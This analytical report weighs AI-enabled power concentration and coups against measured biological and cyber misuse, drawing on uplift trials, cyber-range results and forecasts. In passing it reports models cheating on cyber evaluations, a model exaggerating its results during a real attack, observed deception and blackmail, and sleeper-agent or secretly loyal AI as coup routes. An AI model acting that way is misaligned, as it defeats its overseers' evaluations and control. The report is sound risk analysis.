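# AI power concentration and measured misuse: how much weight should an untested risk get?

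## The objection and what it compares

AI power concentration is the possibility that AI lets a small group gain control over the most important decisions, with no effective check on that group. AI misuse, in the narrow sense, is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, especially through biological or cyber attacks. In both cases the harm comes from people who direct AI systems, rather than from systems acting against their developers. Misuse is easier to measure today. Researchers can give a current model to volunteers in a laboratory, or test it against a practice network, and measure how much it helps, but nobody can stage a coup to measure how much AI would help. Funders, policy advisers and researchers have to decide how much weight to give that difference when they choose which danger to work on.

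### The premise of obedient AI

The comparison assumes that AI does what its controllers want. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, gives a clear version of this assumption in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with about 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He worries first that this country might have hostile aims of its own. He then assumes that problem is solved and asks what people might do with geniuses who follow instructions.

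Two of the remaining dangers concern security. The first is that people anywhere could rent a few of the geniuses, and some of those people would want to kill on a large scale. Today the few people with the skill to do this rarely want to, and Amodei fears that AI would give that skill to people who do. Biological attacks worry him most because they could do so much damage and are so hard to defend against. The second danger is that a government or company owns the whole country of geniuses and uses it to take power. Amodei calls both dangers misuse, but this report uses the word only for the attacks, because the dispute is about how the two dangers rank against each other.

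Amodei says we should worry about the use of AI to seize power "likely substantially more" than about its use in attacks. Yet most of the measurements he cites concern attacks: Anthropic's tests of how much AI helps with biological weapons, and AI-led cyberattacks that have already happened. For seizing power, he can point to surveillance already at work in China, but the drone armies and mass persuasion he describes would require AI systems far stronger than any that existed when he wrote. The objection applies to this kind of ranking, which gives more weight to the risk with less evidence.

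Amodei assumes that AI is obedient only for the sake of argument. Elsewhere in the essay he describes AI systems as unpredictable and hard to control, and lists deception and blackmail among the behaviours that developers have seen. The assumption is useful because it removes rogue AI from the comparison. It also removes a deterrent, since ambitious people might hesitate to attempt a coup with machines that could turn on them.

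### Terms

The debate borrows words from security studies and from statistics, and some of them have looser everyday senses.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm; here, mass harm by biological or cyber attack | A terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen |
| Uplift | How much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as the internet | If 20 novices in 100 finish a task with the internet and 30 in 100 finish it with AI, the uplift is 10 percentage points |
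| Power concentration | A small group gaining control over the decisions that matter most, with no effective check on it | Elections continue, but a few executives settle foreign policy and investment |
| AI-enabled coup | A seizure of state power by a small group in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters | A president cancels an election and robots that obey only him hold the capital |
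| Lock-in | A state of affairs, such as a regime, that becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time | A regime automates its army and economy, so that strikes and uprisings no longer threaten it |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate all rivals together | One country could defeat every other country's forces combined |
| Exclusive access | Use of the most capable AI by a few people while others have only weaker systems | A company's leaders keep the newest model and sell an older one |
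| Secret loyalty | A hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group | A military robot passes its security tests and later takes orders from its maker's chief executive |
| Epistemic asymmetry | The difference in how directly two risks can be tested today | A laboratory can measure a model's hacking skill this month, but has no such test for a coup |
| Precursor | An observable development that should appear before a scenario if the scenario is on its way | An army fields weapons that need no soldier to carry out an order |
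| Likelihood ratio | How probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false | 0.6 if true and 0.2 if false gives a ratio of 3 |
| Shrinkage | Pulling a noisy estimate towards a prior expectation, further the noisier the estimate is | An analyst who expected 2% and gets a very rough estimate of 20% settles much nearer to 2% |

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets three conditions for the extreme case: AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A coup alone is not enough, since a junta that fell after two years would fail the third condition. Evidence that AI could help someone take a capital city therefore supports only part of the claim, and a critic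 may reasonably accept that AI could enable a coup but doubt that the disempowerment would be permanent.

### The objection in premises

The objection runs as follows.

1. Coup and lock-in scenarios need AI capabilities that nobody has yet observed.
2. Researchers can test biological and cyber uplift on current models.
3. A risk that researchers can test deserves more weight than one that they cannot.
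4. Power concentration therefore deserves less weight than biological and cyber misuse.

No one appears to have published this argument in full, though several people have made parts of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), object to governments relying on speculation presented as numbers. They point out that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions, but also accept that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk arrives, it may be too late. Their criticism concerns existential risk from AI in general, so it applies equally to an invented probability for an AI-made pandemic that ends humanity and to one for a permanent dictatorship. It gives a reason to distrust untested estimates, but not to put misuse ahead of concentration.

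AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation, criticises setting priorities based on speculative narratives about superintelligence, partly because these narratives rest on the assumption that technology always advances. This criticism supports the doubt about capabilities in premise 1, but it also gives no reason to prioritise biological and cyber risk.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who shares the worry, came closest to making the objection in conversation when she interviewed the researcher Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address large problems. Qureshi said that the detailed stories of a few executives using AI to take over begin to feel "a bit sci-fi". She asked whether they need extreme assumptions about the speed of AI progress, and remarked that current systems seem capable but haven't changed much. In a written summary of the interview, however, she says the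 strongest objection is that nearly everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, so nearly everyone has a reason to stop it.

LessWrong commenters on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the main research report on the subject, mostly raise other issues. One argues that work against coups may do harm if a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover and be a tenth as bad. Others worry about hackers, or ask why companies train models without safeguards at all. None of them says that measured misuse should come first. The four-premise argument is therefore a reconstruction, and anyone replying to it should check that a particular critic accepts all of it before treating the reply as a refutation.

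### What proponents concede

Proponents grant most of premise 1. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the report behind that LessWrong discussion, for the research organisation Forethought. They identify three things that would raise the risk of a coup: AI workforces loyal to an institution's leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. They write that all three depend on AI much more advanced than today's, meaning systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Loyal workforces and secret loyalties would also require governments and armies to have put AI into important posts.

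80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* concedes even more. It calls the economic routes to concentrated power "quite speculative", admits that the military routes may sound far-fetched, and describes a takeover by sheer cognitive superiority as "even more sci-fi". It says that interference with people's ability to understand events is the least studied of its three routes. It also gives reasons why power might stay distributed. For example, the ceiling on abilities such as persuasion could be low, or automated AI research might not let one developer pull far ahead. Hadshar wrote this profile and co-wrote the Forethought report, so a critic who cites both is citing concessions by the same author. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she says that if AI stayed at its present level forever, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not very much about the extreme kind.

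Admitting that a scenario needs better AI concedes less than the quotations suggest, because the admission is partly about timing. Anyone who expects AI to keep improving can accept it, and Forethought reports that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. The admission may also go out of date, since "today" in that report means April 2025. To get from premise 1 to a low estimate, a critic has to add either that such AI will not arrive soon or that it would not be enough to seize and keep a state. Both claims are arguable, and neither follows from the fact that nobody has seen it yet.

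Not everything in the scenarios is untested. Forethought argues that secret loyalties are more than speculation, because researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. A laboratory demonstration is far from a disloyal army, but it shows that people can examine some components of a coup scenario now.

The claim about misuse tests also needs qualifying. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI and biological risk were nascent, often speculative, and in some cases limited in their methods or in how openly they reported them. Better studies may have appeared since, but even a well-designed uplift trial measures only how much a model helps with a task, not whether someone with that help would want to attack, would persist for months, and would succeed. Amodei considers this gap between useful models and willing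 attackers the best objection to his own fears about biology. The worst biological case he describes is an AI helping to create "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in existing life, which existing life might therefore be unable to break down. That would need systems far beyond any available when he wrote.

The objection often compares one measured part of a biological attack with a complete scenario of dictatorship, which makes the biological risk look better supported. Someone makes this mistake when they count a good uplift trial as evidence for mass deaths but refuse to count a sleeper-agent experiment as evidence for anything. A fair comparison sets whole scenario against whole scenario, or part against part. This narrows the gap in evidence but probably doesn't close it, because current tests cover more of the path to an attack than of the path to a lasting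 regime.

### Three conclusions the objection might support

Premise 3 depends on what "weight" and "test" mean. A risk isn't important just because it can be tested, since a good test might find that AI adds nothing. The results should change people's views in whichever direction they point. A critic who says that power concentration deserves less weight may mean that it is less probable, that estimates of it are less trustworthy, or that it should have lower priority for money and people now.

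In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses a die to distinguish probability from confidence. Someone has seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence that a star will come up is 1/6. The evidence against is 2/6, so the chance of a star could be as high as 4/6 if every unseen side had one. A person who had to name a single probability might go by the sides already seen and answer 1/3.

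Lohn represents a state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He shows that very different states can give the same probability. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give 0.25, because in each the evidence for the event is a quarter of the total evidence. But an expert in the first state knows a great deal and thinks catastrophe unlikely, while one in the second knows almost nothing.

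For coups, the lack of any test is a reason to make the third number large. Making the second number large requires evidence *against* the scenario, such as a finding that armies refuse to deploy weapons they can't control or that rivals catch up with every leader in AI within weeks. The absence of coup-capable AI would be evidence against the scenario only if that absence were less likely if such coups are coming than if they aren't. For a scenario set five or ten years ahead, it may be nearly as likely either way, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

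Low confidence in an argument can still lower a probability estimate indirectly. Anyone who must act on a number despite knowing little has to rely on a general expectation, and a person who thinks elaborate forecasts usually fail will choose a low number. Amodei, discussing the argument that AI systems will inevitably seek power, warns that people who don't build AI underrate how easily "clean-sounding stories" about it turn out wrong. His warning also applies to his own story about drone armies. How far to lower an estimate for this reason depends on how often comparable arguments have failed, and a critic who lowers it should be able to name those arguments.

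The claim about effort differs from the other two because it also depends on what the effort would achieve, how soon the result is needed, and how many people are already working on the problem. For example, the 80,000 Hours profile ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world, but it advises most people, for now, to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because thinking about it is at an early stage and badly executed plans could backfire. A critic could accept that advice without lowering their estimate of the probability. It is a mistake to cite "quite speculative", which describes the evidence, as grounds for a smaller budget without explaining what the money would have achieved.

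## Reading the trials of AI help in biology

The claim that researchers can test biological misuse rests mostly on uplift trials. In an uplift trial, researchers give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use AI, and compare the results. So far, AI has helped novices a great deal with written tasks, but in the one large laboratory trial it made no clear difference to how many people finished. Both findings concern models from mid-2025, which are already old.

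### How an uplift trial works

The control group gets whatever people would have without AI, usually the internet. Without that comparison, researchers would credit AI with everything participants could have found through a search engine. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so that the most able ones don't end up in the same group. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a less dangerous task as a substitute.

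Researchers name a primary endpoint, the one outcome by which they will judge the trial, before they see any results. A trial that records 20 outcomes will probably produce at least one impressive result by luck, and a team that has named its endpoint can't later present that result as the trial's main finding.

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a certain size if that effect is real. A trial with 90% power to detect a doubling of the success rate would miss a real doubling one time in ten, and a trial with 30% power would miss it seven times in ten. Power rises with the number of participants and drops when hardly anyone succeeds in either group, because a few people's luck can then hide a large difference. Researchers call a result null when chance could easily explain the difference between the groups. A null result from a trial with little power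 is weak evidence that there is no effect.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory for four hours a day without a teacher. Their tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials.

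The primary endpoint was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). One more finisher in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

Most of the other measures favoured AI. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates for that task were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But the team tested several outcomes without correcting for their number, so one significant result is weak evidence. AI users also finished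 growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

Only a handful of participants finished, so the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a steadier estimate. The model estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could make success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than the primary endpoint, but it uses far more of the data.

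### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues expected the tasks to be much easier. They predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and chose a sample large enough to detect that difference with 90% power. So few people finished that the trial had much less power than planned. At the internet group's actual success rate, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

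Odds are the chance of finishing divided by the chance of not finishing. Doubling the internet group's odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, which is nine or ten people in the AI group. Tripling them would raise it to about 17%, or 13 people. The trial would have missed a real doubling of the odds nearly two times in three, and a tripling about one time in four.

The number of finishers needed for a significant result shows the same weakness. With five finishers in the internet group, the difference would have been significant on the team's test only if at least 13 people in the AI group had finished. Twelve, more than twice as many, would still have counted as a null result.

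The null result does not show that AI is safe, or even that it doesn't help. Summaries overstate the result when they give the two percentages without the number of participants, or say that AI "provides no uplift" without giving an interval. However, the trial found good evidence against very large effects. For the core tasks together, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a fivefold advantage from mid-2025 models would be hard to reconcile with the data. Anyone who had expected chatbots to turn most novices into competent virologists should have changed their mind.

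The pooled figure of 1.4 does not prove that AI makes attackers 40% more successful. Its interval includes the possibility of no effect, and the tasks cover only part of what an attacker would have to do.

### Trials on paper

Early trials tested planning rather than laboratory work. In 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, a research organisation, asked people to plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. The participants used public versions of the chatbots, which often refused to answer. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

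A year later Anthropic found a large difference in a similar trial of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with only the internet averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was 1.70 times.

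Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, but close enough that the company felt it could not rule out the danger, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic later described this as a precaution. The fivefold threshold was a poor fit for this trial because the control group scored 25%, and even a perfect plan would score only four times that. An uplift ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the control group's score.

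In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, from multiple-choice questions on virology to long programming tasks. Ten people without a science background worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 participants had a science background and some programming experience. They did the long tasks, either with AI or without it, and most did only one.

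Across all eight question sets, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. Of the participants, 89.6% said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

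The effect is large, and the whole interval lies well above 1. But it rests on few people. Ten participants answered most of the kinds of question, and answering many questions doesn't make them more typical of novices in general. The participants also knew when they had AI, and some found questions from two of the sets online. These problems make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they would have to be severe to explain a fourfold difference.

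### Why paper and laboratory give different answers

The two 2026 studies both gave participants o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the models can't explain the difference between them. The studies differed in how much of the task the AI could do by itself. On a written question, the AI can produce the whole answer and the person only has to copy it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than novices who used them, which suggests that the novices sometimes made the answers worse. In a laboratory, someone has to keep cells free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial, including the one with access to the best chatbots available, named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

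The scoring also differed. Anthropic gave partial credit for each part of a plan, whereas the laboratory trial's primary endpoint required people to complete all three tasks. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made at least one error that the graders considered critical. If the company had counted only plans without such errors, both groups would have scored zero and the trial would have found no difference between them. Likewise, when Hong's team counted the steps people completed instead of the number of people who finished, the AI group did better. Partial credit shows whether AI helps people make any progress, while counting only complete successes comes closer to measuring what matters in an attack.

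Some of the laboratory failures that look like a lack of manual skill began with bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND from November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the original study's DNA task. Participants in that task had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set before doing anything by hand. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

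The notebooks show that many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, so practical skill may have been a smaller barrier than it first appeared. But the 29 may have been more capable than the rest, in which case better advice would not have given everyone a 41% chance. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but nobody has tested it with people in a laboratory.

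### Evidence on newer models

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a laboratory uplift trial with 2026 models. A member of the Active Site team, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, reports that the team's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new leading models came out while it was running. To keep up, the author proposes a large trial every six months with quicker tests in between, and thinks that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Until then, the objection's claim that researchers can test biological uplift on current models is true only of the quick tests, not of the large trials, which are the most informative.

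The quick tests are mostly benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that a model answers without human participants. One error is to treat a benchmark score as uplift. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting in their own specialities. A few months later o3 was among the models available to Hong's novices, who finished no more often than the control group. A benchmark measures what a model knows, but uplift also depends on whether a person can ask the right questions, recognise a wrong answer and carry out a right one. The error usually appears as a claim about what AI lets people do, made without citing a control group.

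Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test models on the judgement that laboratory work requires. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. Scores on such tests don't show how much a model would help a novice, who may only need standard steps explained, which a low-scoring model might manage, or may be unable to use the help of a high-scoring one. Benchmarks were more useful for safety when models scored below experts, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to replace one. As METR notes, models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks,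 so the scores can no longer rule out the danger.

Developers combine such scores with small human trials and expert opinion to judge each new model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June the company had already called its CB-2 verdict on an earlier model, Mythos 5, much less clear than previous ones.

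The evidence behind these verdicts includes tests with human participants and automated tasks such as designing RNA sequences. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, lists the weaknesses that kept that earlier 2026 model below CB-2. The model tended to overcomplicate plans and couldn't reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. When people used it to plan a biological catastrophe, graders judged none of the plans fully workable. *Section 2* of the summary notes that the model had reached the top of the scale on many tests, which left more of the decision to judgement.

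The judgment that a model has reached CB-1 is therefore a conclusion from partial evidence about what the model could help someone do. It doesn't mean that Anthropic has watched novices make anything dangerous, and it doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, which used older models and could easily have missed a moderate effect. There is even less evidence on CB-2. METR points out that a trial with teams of experts would be much harder to run than one with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define. Yet new weapons made by skilled teams are among the worst biological scenarios, so a critic who says that misuse is measurable should specify which kind of misuse they mean.

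### From a task to mass deaths

A catastrophe would take five steps, and the laboratory trial covers part of one.

| Step | What would have to happen | What the trials cover |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone wants to kill on a large scale and keeps trying for months | Nothing, since the participants were volunteers doing harmless work |
| Materials | They get equipment and supplies without anyone stopping them | Anthropic graded written plans; Hong and colleagues supplied a full laboratory |
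| Production | They make a dangerous agent and enough of it | Separate, simplified tasks with harmless materials |
| Release | The agent reaches many people and still works | Nothing in the laboratory trial |
| Response | Detection, treatment and public health measures fail to contain it | Nothing |

The risk depends on the number of serious attempts and on the chance that an attempt gets through every later step. If AI made success in production 1.4 times as likely and changed nothing else, it would make a catastrophe 1.4 times as likely. For example, if one attempt in 1,000 (an invented figure) would have succeeded without AI, 1.4 in 1,000 would succeed with it. But AI could also raise the number of attempts by encouraging people who would never have tried, or improve the response by speeding up vaccine development. The uplift measured in a trial could therefore be higher or lower than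 AI's effect on the overall risk.

How much a ratio matters also depends on who was in the trial. Most novices fail with or without AI, so even a large ratio may add few successes. A trained biologist starts from a higher chance of success, so a smaller ratio could add more successes. We can infer little about trained biologists from Hong's result.

Nobody can run an experiment on the whole chain, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked for judgements. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. It asked for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident or an attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion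 of damage. The median answer was 0.3%.

When 65 of the forecasters returned three months later and learned the result of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Before the results came out, the researchers had asked how the forecasters would change their estimates if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median forecaster would then put the risk at 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore roughly double the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak. That makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents, or from people who already have the skills.

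These figures are opinions about the unmeasured steps, and the forecasters disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as high. This gap is far larger than the change from 0.3% to 0.7% that a striking new trial would produce. The group had also misjudged the one part that researchers could check. The median forecast was that 12% of the trial's participants would finish with the internet and 27% with AI. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. The forecasters who had predicted the trial best gave a lower median risk of an outbreak, 0.18%, and cut it to 0.10% after the result.

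The forecasts are still useful because they show how much informed people think a laboratory result should change an estimate of the real danger. But the 0.3% is a judgement rather than a measurement, as is any estimated probability of an AI-enabled coup. The difference is that a good trial provides some experimental evidence for one step behind the 0.3%.

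## Reading the tests of AI cyber capability

Cyber tests keep up with new models better than laboratory trials in biology do, because a model can carry out a computer attack by itself and evaluators need neither volunteers nor a laboratory. By December 2026 the best models could break into a well-protected practice network without human help. But breaking into a practice network, helping a human attacker and carrying out a real attack are different things, and people often cite evidence of one as evidence of another.

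### Models working alone

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds practice networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Later tests used newer models and harder ranges.

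| AISI report | Range | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
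| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

The difference between three successes in ten and six in ten could easily be due to chance, so on its own it is weak evidence that Mythos Preview had improved. Better evidence is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not finish.

Luck is a much less likely explanation for the December results. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the Zero Energy range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, but its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

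AISI also estimates how fast such abilities are growing. It records how long human experts need for each of a set of smaller tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time of the best models' horizon at eight months in November 2025, and had shortened that to 4.7 months by February 2026. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The research firm Lyptus separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

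The doubling times roughly agree, but they rest on few long tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The longest takes 12 hours, so any exact horizon well beyond that is an extrapolation. A model whose horizon doubles can do longer tasks, but attacks don't necessarily become twice as common or twice as damaging.

### Practice networks and defended ones

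The Last Ones had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy was more realistic but still had nobody to respond to an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a typical company: the network was small, used no cloud services and had no real users. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. They began partway through an attack, so the test can't show how often they would have got that far.

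Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices his agency often sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that Zero Energy may be safer than many live networks. What the test shows about a real organisation depends on that organisation's defences, so it is wrong both to claim that AI can now hack anyone and to dismiss the test as "only a simulation".

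The results could also understate or overstate a model's skill. AISI calls its December figures a floor, since more computing time or better supporting software could improve them. But in July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut may get a high score without the skill the test was supposed to measure, so evaluators have to read the record of a run as well as its score.

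### Human attackers with AI

There are few controlled studies of human attackers. The most informative is a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). All 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks from beginning to end, and half of them were given AI. Most of the differences in completion between the two groups were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised success by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical skills.

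Almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks, which limits this trial in the same way as the large biology trial. But the biology team switched off the models' safeguards, while half of the AI users in RAND's trial had a model refuse a request. RAND therefore measured how much people were helped by models with safeguards on. AISI's range tests used models with safeguards off, so the difference between the two results reflects the effect of the safeguards as well as the human factor.

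AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue. If so, AI could increase the number of people who attempt an attack even when it does little to raise the success rate of those who would have tried anyway.

Newer models soon surpassed the ones in that trial. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer. Using models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the program could now do what participants with chatbots could not.

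No novices took part in the second study, so the conclusion is an inference, but it is safer than inferring laboratory success from a biology benchmark, because here the AI does the whole task and the user only has to start it. Human involvement may even make the AI perform worse. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people who used AI in a live hacking contest and ran AI agents on the same challenges. The best agent scored enough for second place, while the human teams' poor prompts often held their AI back. This study had no randomly chosen group without AI, so it can't measure uplift.

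*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), an older comparison, has a similar weakness. Meta had 62 employees work for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with its Llama 3 model as well. Everyone used the model second, so any improvement could have come from practice. No one appears to have published a randomised trial of human attackers using models from late 2026.

### Real attacks

Real attacks involve people who want to do harm, which no test can reproduce. The best-documented case is an espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted and labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's November 2025 report attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that directed Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining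 login details that didn't work.

The 80 to 90% figure measures the share of labour done by AI, not how much AI added to the attackers' capability. A state agency might have run the same operation with more staff, in which case AI only made it cheaper. For a group that could never have hired the staff, the same share of labour would make the attack possible.

Later evidence suggests that such use is spreading. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts from Anthropic's investigations of people using AI for cyber operations. But Anthropic sees only its own users, and can investigate only those it catches. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC has seen a rise in attacks with autonomous AI tools since September 2026, and some of these attacks broke into organisations or disrupted their work. The attackers exploited old weaknesses with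 simple methods, but worked faster. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that they often ran the tools on cheap open models. The attacks on record therefore needed much less skill than Zero Energy, and they don't confirm that criminals can do what Astra did there.

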